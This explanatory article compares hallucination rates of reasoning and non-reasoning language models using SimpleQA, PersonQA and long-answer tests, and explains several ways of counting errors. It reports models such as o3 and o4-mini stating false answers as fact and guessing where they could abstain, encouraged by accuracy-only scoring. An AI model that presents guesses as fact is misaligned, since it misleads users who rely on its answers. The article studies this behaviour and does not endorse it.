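# Do Reasoning Models Hallucinate More Than Their Non-Reasoning Predecessors? The Evidence

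## Reasoning models, hallucination and four ways of counting errors

A reasoning model is a large language model given extra training to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the approach famous. Reasoning models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science problems. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

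In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave false answers more often than the older o1. The rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. This is surprising, because one might expect a model that checks its own working to hallucinate less. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right as well as more wrong, but it had no settled explanation.

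Later evidence is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that do not exist, found that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that switching reasoning on lets a model retrieve simple facts that it otherwise almost never produces. Both findings can be true because inventing details about a fictitious thing and recalling a real fact are different tasks. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from similar differences in what is being measured, so it helps to define the terms before looking at more numbers.

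### How a model learns to reason

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. Further training on example conversations and human preferences turns the base model into a *chat model* (also called an instruct model). Reasoning training adds another stage or sometimes replaces part of the chat training.

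Before reasoning models, users could get a chat model to work through a problem by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this prompting technique from reasoning models, which write out their thinking without being asked. They also note that, apart from a few experimental designs, reasoning models have no obvious structural difference from other models. So if reasoning models hallucinate more or less than others, the cause is probably their training or the extra text they write before answering.

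Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sort the training into three routes. Reinforcement learning alone is the simplest to describe. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero this way, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the recipe. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model writes 16 attempts. A program then scores each attempt, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The training algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with those of its group,

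$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

and makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely in future and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Nobody checks the reasoning itself. An honest "I don't know" earns the same accuracy reward as a wrong answer, which is to say none. Over the course of this training R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its answers grew much longer.

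R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-thought. DeepSeek therefore trained its main model, R1, in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning (the "cold start"), applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Yao and colleagues, fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning has become the standard route for flagship models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and the GLM-Z1 series.

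R1's factual recall rose and fell during training. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 17.8% right after the cold start, 28.2% after the first round of reinforcement learning, 24.9% after the second fine-tuning and 30.1% at the end. Reasoning training therefore combines stages that can have different effects.

The remaining route is distillation alone. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate reasoning text from a stronger one and uses no reinforcement learning. This is cheap, and many small open reasoning models are made this way, including the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

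OpenAI discloses less. It says it trained its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which is not enough for an outsider to tell with confidence which of these routes it used for o1 or o3.

### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "hallucination" for failures at three rather different jobs.

The most familiar task is closed-book recall, in which the model has to answer from what it stored during training, without a web search or a document to consult. For example, someone might ask which Dutch player scored in a given match. A hallucination here is a false answer.

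When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, a hallucination is any statement that the text does not support, even a true one. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where they took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but still a hallucination. A model that knows more facts has no obvious advantage at this task, and could even do worse if it fills gaps in the document from memory.

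The third job is to recognize a question that has no good answer. HalluLens includes requests for information about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, a name the researchers made by mixing real ones. Other tests use questions that lack necessary information or contain a false premise. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing.

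Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most, as inconsistency with the supplied text or the training data. They treat falsehood about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful for fixing errors, since the two problems have different remedies. But most comparisons of reasoning models grade answers against facts about the world and call the false ones hallucinations, so their numbers make sense only under that broader definition.

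### SimpleQA

Many of these comparisons use SimpleQA, a closed-book test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

Paid annotators wrote the questions using web sources, and a second annotator answered each question independently. OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered a random 1,000 of these and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. After reading the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. But in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicates, and cut the set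 to 1,000 cleaner questions.

Another filter let annotators keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This makes the test hard, as intended, but it probably also biases the test somewhat against the GPT-4 family, which complicates comparisons that use GPT-4o as the non-reasoning baseline. As a check, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that they scored low too. This shows that the questions are hard in general, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias.

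Another language model, the grader, compares each response with the reference answer and labels it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A correct response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. For example, if the scorer was Wout Weghorst, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored ..." is incorrect. "Not attempted" covers responses that admit ignorance or suggest looking up the answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

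### Four rates

Suppose a model answers $C$ questions correctly and $W$ wrongly, and abstains on $A$. Its error rate can be calculated in three ways, depending on the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models that are useful for comparing these rates. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and abstained 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and abstained 52%.

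| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $C/(C+W+A)$ | 24% | 22% |
| Errors per question | $W/(C+W+A)$ | 75% | 26% |
| Errors per attempt | $W/(C+W)$ | 76% | 54% |
| Errors when not correct | $W/(W+A)$ | 99% | 33% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini. It got roughly 90 more questions right but also roughly 2,100 more wrong, and a leaderboard that counts only correct answers leaves out the second difference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring is one reason hallucinations persist. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for each right answer and zero for an abstention, and subtracting $p$ points for each wrong answer. The two models tie when $24 - 75p = 22 - 26p$, or $p \approx 0.04$. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as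 a right answer does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The models rank in the same order on all three error rates, but the size of the improvement differs considerably. Errors per question and errors when not correct both fall by about two thirds. Errors per attempt fall by less than a third, and gpt-5-thinking-mini is still wrong more often than right when it attempts an answer.

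So most of the gain comes from abstaining. Was the abstaining any good, or did the newer model just answer less? Suppose it had exactly o4-mini's knowledge and had abstained on 52% of the questions at random. It would then have ended up with around 12% right. It got 22%, so the abstentions must have fallen mainly on questions that it would have got wrong. (The two models surely don't have identical knowledge, so this is a rough check.)

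Each rate leaves something out. Errors per question drop to zero for a model that never answers. Errors per attempt don't reflect how often a model attempts an answer, so they can hide large differences. On a HalluLens test of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o have similar error rates per attempt, 48% and 45%. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Converting the published figures gives errors per question of about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, and errors when not correct of about 9% and 91%. But GPT-4o also answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for Llama, so it isn't obvious that anyone would prefer Llama.

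Errors when not correct is the least intuitive of the three. It asks what a model does with the questions that it fails to get right: does it admit as much, or make something up? A model that never abstains scores 100% however much it knows. One that gets 95 questions in 100 right and guesses at the other five will look worse than one that gets ten right, 45 wrong and abstains on 45, which scores 50%. The rates are tied together by

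$$\text{errors per question} = \text{errors when not correct} \times (1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

so a new model that has learned more facts can give fewer wrong answers than the old one and still have a worse rate of errors when not correct.

On a test with only unanswerable questions, every attempt is an error, so errors per attempt are always 100% and the other two rates are equal.

All three measures are called "hallucination rate", which makes them easy to confuse. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the SimpleQA hallucination rate is errors per question. The card describes the test as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers", which suggests errors per attempt, but o4-mini's 24% accuracy, 75% hallucination rate and 1% abstentions add up to 100%, so the rate must be per question. Bang and colleagues use errors per attempt for short questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and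 colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses errors when not correct, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. Artificial Analysis kept that definition when it revised the test in October 2026. Under these three definitions, gpt-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is 26%, 54% and 33% respectively.

Some studies report no error rate. Yao and colleagues ask in their title whether reasoning models are more prone to hallucination, but they mainly compare accuracy, which can drop because a model gives more false answers or because it abstains more often. The instructions given to models also matter. Jackson and colleagues tell every model in advance that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and a model might well abstain less often without that hint.

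Long answers need a fourth rate, because a 300-word biography can get some claims right and others wrong. This rate, errors per claim, is the number of false claims divided by the number of factual claims in the answer. Some papers report the complement, factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model grader first breaks the text into small statements. For example, Bang and colleagues split a sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. The grader then checks each claim, against Wikipedia in HalluLens and against the open web in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.

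This measure's weakness is that it ignores the length of an answer. An answer with 10 claims, two of them false, has an error rate of 20%. An answer with 40 claims, six of them false, has a lower rate of 15% but contains three times as many false claims. A model can also improve its rate by writing only a few safe sentences. HalluLens guards against that by also counting the supported claims in an answer, up to a target of 32.

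### Four meanings of "predecessor"

The term "predecessors" is also loose in the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more than their predecessors. Researchers have compared reasoning models with four kinds of earlier or simpler model, and a different factor varies in each comparison.

The most tightly controlled comparison runs the same model with thinking on and off, which Qwen3-32B and some other models allow. The weights are the same in both modes, so size and training data can't explain any difference. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) follows individual trivia questions across the two modes in several Qwen3 models and finds that thinking corrects some wrong answers and overturns some right ones, so a small net change may hide many changed answers. This design can't detect the effect of reasoning training. If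 that training made a model less likely to abstain, the model may abstain less in both modes.

Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires comparing the reasoning model with its starting model, the checkpoint from which that training began. For R1 that is DeepSeek-V3-Base. Yao and colleagues prefer this comparison when it is available, and in principle it is the right one, but the starting model is often a base model without any chat training. They had to show such models three worked examples to get answers in a usable format. They gave the chat and reasoning models the same examples to keep the comparison fair, but DeepSeek reports that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse, so this may handicap the reasoning models. R1 also differs from V3-Base in more than reasoning training, because it was trained on ordinary writing skills and human preferences too.

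DeepSeek-V3, the model that most people compare with R1, is neither of these. DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, using different kinds of further training. Papers are often imprecise about this. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe reasoning models as built on chat models such as DeepSeek-V3. Yao and colleagues used V3 because V3-Base was too expensive to run and no company offered access to it. Comparing R1 with V3 is right for a user choosing between them, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because a gap could come either from something that V3's chat training added or from something that R1's reasoning training took away.

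By "predecessor", companies usually mean the previous product. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking and GPT-4o as the predecessor of gpt-5-main, the version that answers without long thinking. Anything can change between products, including the pretraining data, the size of the model and how hard the developer pushed it to abstain, and OpenAI publishes little about any of this. Size alone can matter a lot. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 on PersonQA because smaller models store less knowledge. The model behind a product name can also change. OpenAI reported o4-mini's SimpleQA result as 20% right and 79% wrong in April 2025, and as 24% and 75% in August, with a note that comparison figures come from the latest version of each live model.

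The rise from 16% to 33% between o1 and o3, which started the argument, belongs in this last group. Because o1 was already a reasoning model, this rise can't show by itself what reasoning training does to a model that had none. The same goes for the fall in wrong answers from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini.

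## OpenAI's short-answer tests, from GPT-4o to o3 and o4-mini

Before o3 came out, OpenAI had compared its first reasoning models with non-reasoning ones on two closed-book tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. The reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers. OpenAI published the results in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models.

The cards don't give the number of questions in PersonQA, any examples or the grading rules. Keeping the questions private makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test or see what counts as a wrong answer, whereas anyone can download SimpleQA.

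### The first reasoning models did better than GPT-4o

When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in October 2024, they tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and abstained on 1%. o1-preview got 43% right and 48% wrong, and abstained on 9%.

The small models differed mainly in how often they abstained. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and o1-mini 8.1%, but GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% wrong and o1-mini 63.4%, because o1-mini abstained on 28.5%. If o1-mini had the same knowledge as GPT-4o-mini and abstained at random, it would have got about 6% right. So o1-mini was better than chance at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, but it wasn't very good at it, since almost nine in ten of the answers it did give were wrong.

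OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggested that reasoning models may use their thinking to recognize when they don't know something. Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives this some indirect support. They asked models each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most frequent answer with how often that answer was right. The two roughly matched for o1-preview, more closely than for the other models. When o1-preview kept changing its answer, its most frequent answer was usually wrong, so a model could in principle use this inconsistency as a signal to abstain. But when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

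OpenAI (2024) published its system card for the finished o1 in December, with results on both tests. From GPT-4o to o1, wrong answers fell from 61% to 44% on SimpleQA and from 30% to 20% on PersonQA, and correct answers rose on both. On PersonQA, o1-mini gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o-mini (27%, compared with 52%) but also fewer correct ones (20%, compared with 28%). OpenAI concluded that its reasoning models hallucinated less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but added that these tests leave out whole fields, such as chemistry.

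These comparisons are between products, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Still, the figures OpenAI had published by the end of 2024 suggested that its reasoning models did not hallucinate more than GPT-4o.

### o3-mini and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next small reasoning model, o3-mini, seemed to continue the trend. OpenAI (2025) reported in January that it answered 14.8% of PersonQA questions wrong, about half o1-mini's rate, and 21.7% right, slightly more than o1-mini's 19.6%.

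That card had no SimpleQA result for o3-mini. OpenAI published one four weeks later, in a bar chart in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025). o3-mini got 15% right and 80.3% wrong, whereas o1-mini had been wrong on 60% in the December card. So on SimpleQA o3-mini hallucinated more than any other model OpenAI had reported on except GPT-4o-mini, although it had hallucinated less than all of them on the other test.

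The difference is mostly due to abstention. Judging by the sum of its right and wrong answers, o3-mini attempted about 95% of SimpleQA but only 37% of PersonQA. Other models also attempted fewer questions on PersonQA, but the gap was much smaller (99% and 81% for GPT-4o-mini). Perhaps models refuse questions about people more often than general trivia, or perhaps OpenAI used different instructions for the two tests, but it hasn't published enough to tell. Either way, a low hallucination rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on the other.

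OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet and had improved it mainly by scaling up pretraining. It did not produce a long chain of thought before answering. It got 62.5% of SimpleQA right and 37.1% wrong. On PersonQA, OpenAI (2025) reported 78% right and 19% wrong. Its error rate was about the same as o1's (20%), but it got 23 points more right. A big enough model could evidently match o1's error rate without reasoning first, and while rarely abstaining.

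The launch version of the GPT-4.5 card also seems to contain a mistake. It lists GPT-4o as 28% right and 52% wrong on PersonQA, the same figures the o1 card gives for GPT-4o-mini. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, published after o3's release, cites the GPT-4.5 card but gives GPT-4o's hallucination rate as 30%, so OpenAI probably corrected the number later. o3 was wrong on 33%, which is much better than GPT-4o's original 52% but slightly worse than the 30%.

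### The April 2025 reversal

OpenAI published the o3 and o4-mini system card on April 16, 2025. The only hallucination results in the first version were PersonQA rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. A later version added results from SimpleQA, where OpenAI reported that o1 was wrong on 44% of questions, o3 on 51% and o4-mini on 79%.

OpenAI measured several of these models again in August 2025, for the GPT-5 card and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open models. The table lists the results in order of publication, and each cell gives the percentage right, then the percentage wrong.

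| Published | Model | Reasoning model? | SimpleQA | PersonQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | GPT-4o | no | 38 / 61 | 50 / 30 |
| Dec 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | no | 9 / 90 | 28 / 52 |
| Dec 2024 | o1-preview | yes | 42 / 44 | 55 / 23 |
| Dec 2024 | o1-mini | yes | 7 / 60 | 20 / 27 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | yes | 47 / 44 | 55 / 20 |
| Jan–Feb 2025 | o3-mini | yes | 15 / 80 | 22 / 15 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | no | 63 / 37 | 78 / 19 |
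| Apr 2025 | o1, again | yes | 47 / 44 | 47 / 16 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | yes | 49 / 51 | 59 / 33 |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | yes | 20 / 79 | 36 / 48 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-4o, again | no | 44 / 52 | – |
| Aug 2025 | o3, again | yes | 54 / 46 | – |
| Aug 2025 | o4-mini, again | yes | 24 / 75 | 36 wrong |

For the small models, the reversal on SimpleQA happened before April. Wrong answers rose from 60% for o1-mini to 80% for o3-mini, then stayed about the same at 79% for o4-mini. On PersonQA, the jump came with o4-mini.

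### Did o3 just answer more questions?

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". It thought this effect was minor on SimpleQA and stronger on PersonQA.

Checking this requires the share of questions each model attempted, which the card leaves out. That share is the sum of the right and wrong percentages, if both are percentages of all the questions. They are for SimpleQA, as o4-mini's figures have already shown.

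PersonQA's hallucination rate is probably also errors per question, though this is less certain than for SimpleQA. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but it describes SimpleQA the same way and defines the two metrics once for both tests. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as answering the question incorrectly, without mentioning attempts.

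On that reading, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. About 25% of o1's attempted answers were wrong, compared with about 36% of o3's.

It's possible to split the rise into two parts, because errors per question equal the share attempted multiplied by errors per attempt:

$$\text{o1: } 0.63 \times 0.254 = 0.16 \qquad \text{o3: } 0.92 \times 0.359 = 0.33$$

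If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions but had o1's error rate per attempt, it would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions. So answering more accounts for 7 points of the 17-point rise, and a higher error rate per attempt accounts for the other 10. If the error rate is changed first instead, answering more accounts for 10 points and the higher error rate for 7. By this accounting, OpenAI's explanation covers roughly half the rise.

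However, the questions that o1 skipped were probably harder than the ones it answered. Suppose o3 matched o1's results on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, with 47 right and 16 wrong. It would have got 12 right and 17 wrong on the 29 extra questions. Its errors per attempt would have gone up even though it hadn't got worse at any question. The published totals are equally consistent with o3 also having become less reliable on questions that o1 could answer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require question-by-question results, which OpenAI hasn't released.

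Even if the explanation is entirely right, it describes only what changed, not why o3 answered questions that o1 would have skipped or whether the change was an improvement. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $p$ points, o1 and o3 tie on PersonQA when $47 - 16p = 59 - 33p$, or $p \approx 0.7$. So o3 is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and o1 is better for someone who thinks it does more harm than that.

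On SimpleQA the change from o1 to o3 was smaller, but it added more wrong answers for each additional right one. o1 attempted 91% of the questions and o3 attempted essentially all of them. Per 100 questions, o3 gave nine more answers than o1, for a net increase of two right and seven wrong, so o1 scores higher once the penalty $p$ for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.3.

If PersonQA's hallucination rate is really errors per attempt, o3 looks considerably worse, because the share of attempted answers that were wrong would have doubled, from 16% to 33%. More attempts could not by themselves explain any of that increase, though the harder-questions argument could still apply. I think this reading is unlikely given the definitions above, but OpenAI could settle it by stating the denominator.

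### Does size explain o4-mini?

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor PersonQA result to its smaller size. That is consistent with the model's low accuracy, but it explains the high error rate less well, because the earlier small reasoning models got fewer PersonQA questions right than o4-mini and also got far fewer wrong. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but it describes all of them as smaller, faster versions.

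o4-mini abstained on only 16% of PersonQA questions, compared with about 53% for o1-mini and 63% for o3-mini. It got 14 more questions in 100 right than o3-mini did, and 33 more wrong. A lack of knowledge limits how many questions a model can get right, but the model can still decline the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that declining can even be easier for a small model, because one that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

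OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 card that gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, answered only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But it answered 31% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it abstained on the other 58%.

Because size matters when choosing a baseline, the natural non-reasoning counterpart for o4-mini is GPT-4o-mini, and o4-mini did better on every figure in the table. It gave wrong answers 79% of the time on SimpleQA, compared with 90% for GPT-4o-mini, and 48% of the time on PersonQA, compared with 52%. It also got more answers right on both tests. The PersonQA gap is small enough that I wouldn't rely on it, given how much these numbers vary between system cards.

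### The same models, measured again

o1 was 55% right and 20% wrong on PersonQA in the December 2024 card, and 47% right and 16% wrong in the April 2025 card. OpenAI had warned that such figures "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but eight points of accuracy is a lot. The choice of baseline also changes the story. Against the December figures, o3's error rate rose by about two thirds instead of doubling. But the trade looks worse, with only 4 more right answers per 100 questions in return for 13 more wrong ones.

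o4-mini moved even further. Its PersonQA error rate was 48% in April and 36% in the OpenAI gpt-oss card in August. A quarter of the most alarming number in the April card had gone in less than four months, under the same product name. The model, the instructions or the grading could have changed.

Between the earlier cards and August, o3's error rate on SimpleQA fell by five points and GPT-4o's by nine. Chance is a poor explanation for drops this large, because with 4,326 questions the standard error on a rate near 50% is about 0.8 points. Comparisons within a single card are therefore safer than comparisons across cards.

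In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA without web access, the reasoning model o3 was wrong on 46% of the questions and the non-reasoning GPT-4o on 52%. o4-mini was much worse than GPT-4o, at 75%, but those two models differ in size as well as reasoning, and the card has no figure for GPT-4o-mini. Of the newer models, gpt-5-thinking was also wrong less often than gpt-5-main, which answers without long thinking (40% versus 47%).

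In both pairs, the reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers because it got more questions right, even though it abstained less often. GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the questions and o3 on almost none, while gpt-5-main abstained on 7% and gpt-5-thinking on 5%. By contrast, o1-mini got no more questions right than GPT-4o-mini but abstained more often.

As a result, the ranking depends on the measure. o3 has a lower error rate than GPT-4o per question and per attempt, but a higher one among questions not answered correctly (100%, against about 93% for GPT-4o), because it almost never declined to answer those questions. The GPT-5 pair shows the same reversal, though the gap is only about two points (89% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for gpt-5-main). SimpleQA's question filter probably makes GPT-4o look somewhat worse than a neutral set of questions would, so o3's six-point lead may be overstated.

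### Headlines and replies

According to Techzine, TechCrunch was the first outlet to report the PersonQA results. In May, a New York Times article brought the story to a much wider audience. The article, which also ran in The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), reported that reasoning systems were producing "more errors, not fewer" and that the hallucination rate on one test was as high as 79%. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* made similar claims.

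The 79% is o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA. The only earlier OpenAI model the article compared it with was o1, another reasoning model. Including GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model with a 90% error rate on the same test, would have given readers a rather different impression. Futurism had already confused the two kinds of model in February, when it called GPT-4o a "reasoning" model while reporting its SimpleQA error rate.

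OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. Her first claim is consistent with the o1 card, where o1 did better than GPT-4o on both tests, but she also conceded that hallucination rates rose after o1.

An interviewee in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) also disputed the Times article, arguing that o3 hallucinates more because it will "take more swings at the plate". The interviewee meant that o3 guesses repeatedly while working towards an answer. OpenAI's explanation sounds similar, but it refers to the number of claims o3 ends up making. The short-answer results are relevant only to OpenAI's explanation, since they count one final answer per question.

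The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the rise from 16% to 33% on PersonQA interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had shared almost nothing about the test. OpenAI later added results from SimpleQA, a public test, which partly address this concern. The hallucination rate also rose from o1 to o3 on that test, but by much less, from 44% to 51%.

Whether o3 did worse than its non-reasoning predecessors depends on which model it is compared with. Against GPT-4o's original figures, o3 was better on SimpleQA (51% wrong against 61%) and slightly worse on PersonQA (33% against 30%). It was clearly worse on both tests than GPT-4.5, released less than two months earlier. But GPT-4.5's advantage may come from its size, since it was a very large and expensive model, and OpenAI said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o.

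All of these figures also come from models working without web search. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, OpenAI reports that o3 with browsing was wrong on 2.4% of PersonQA and 4.6% of SimpleQA. Browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, but many developers who build on OpenAI's models don't use it. With error rates this low, flaws in the test start to matter. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on SimpleQA, but OpenAI's staff reviewed the results by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible faults in the grading.

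## Developers' tests on long answers and everyday chat traffic

SimpleQA and PersonQA test one fact at a time. An explanation or a biography contains many facts, which the model also has to choose, so it has many more chances to be wrong. OpenAI tested its models on longer answers for the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. o3's error rate was about four times GPT-4o's on biographies written without web access, but the two models were about equal on everyday ChatGPT questions with web access.

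### How a grader scores a long answer

OpenAI took some of its prompts from two public benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies of notable people. The LongFact prompts are questions, written by a language model, that require detailed answers. LongFact-Objects questions are about specific things, such as a person or a place, and LongFact-Concepts questions are about broad ideas.

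The grader, o3, first read an answer and listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. OpenAI split these claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another copy of o3, along with the prompt and answer. This copy searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The result is a rate of errors per claim.

A wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death. Because the score is a rate per claim, a model can also do well by writing only a few safe sentences. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims each model made on these two benchmarks, and it doesn't make clear whether an "unsure" claim counts as an error.

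### Biographies and explanations without web access

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong, first with browsing off and then with browsing on.

| Model | Reasoning model? | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.9 / – | 1.1 / – | 5.6 / – |
| gpt-5-main | no | 0.8 / – | 1.3 / – | 6.9 / – |
| o3 | yes | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.9 / 5.1 | 24.2 / 5.7 |
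| o4-mini | yes | 2.3 / 3.1 | 9.6 / 4.1 | 37.7 / 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 1.1 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | yes | 0.9 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | yes | 0.9 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 1.9 | 7.8 / 2.1 |

OpenAI published these figures as bar charts, and it is easy to match a bar to the wrong model. In the card's text, OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets of prompts. With browsing off, only the bars at 5.9%, 7.9% and 24.2% fit that description, so they must be o3's. Only the order of the legend distinguishes GPT-4o from gpt-5-main, but their rates are so close that swapping them would barely matter.

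Without browsing, o3 got about one in four claims wrong in the biographies it wrote, and o4-mini got more than one in three wrong. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got about one in 18 wrong. None of OpenAI's short-answer tests were as unfavorable to its reasoning models.

The gap is odd because in the same card o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, also without browsing. A lack of factual knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain it. But a SimpleQA question requires a single fact, whereas a biography can include any number of details. Perhaps GPT-4o included only well-known facts, while o3 added details it had learned only partially. This would fit OpenAI's earlier remark that o3 makes more claims.

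Suppose GPT-4o's biography contains 20 claims, and o3 makes the same 20 with the same accuracy, then adds others, half of them wrong. To reach an overall error rate of 24.2%, o3 would have to add about 14 claims. Its biography would have to be much more detailed, and the added details very unreliable. That's possible, but without the claim counts nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it happened, or whether o3 also made more mistakes on the basic facts.

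The small GPT-5 models show that a model can answer few factual questions correctly and still have a low error rate in long answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but its error rate on FActScore, which checks claims in biographies, was a tenth of o4-mini's. gpt-5-thinking-nano got 11% of SimpleQA questions right, but only 7.8% of its claims in biographies were wrong. These models presumably leave out much of what they would get wrong. Their biographies may therefore contain little information, which the error rate per claim doesn't measure.

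Among the newer models, reasoning no longer came with a higher error rate. On LongFact, gpt-5-thinking and the non-reasoning gpt-5-main were within 0.3 points of each other. On FActScore, gpt-5-thinking's rate was about half of gpt-5-main's. OpenAI trains gpt-5-thinking to reason through reinforcement learning, as it did with o3, so that kind of training doesn't have to produce a high error rate on long answers. OpenAI says reducing factual hallucinations, especially on open-ended questions, was one of its focuses in training GPT-5, but it doesn't say which changes reduced them.

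### The same prompts with browsing

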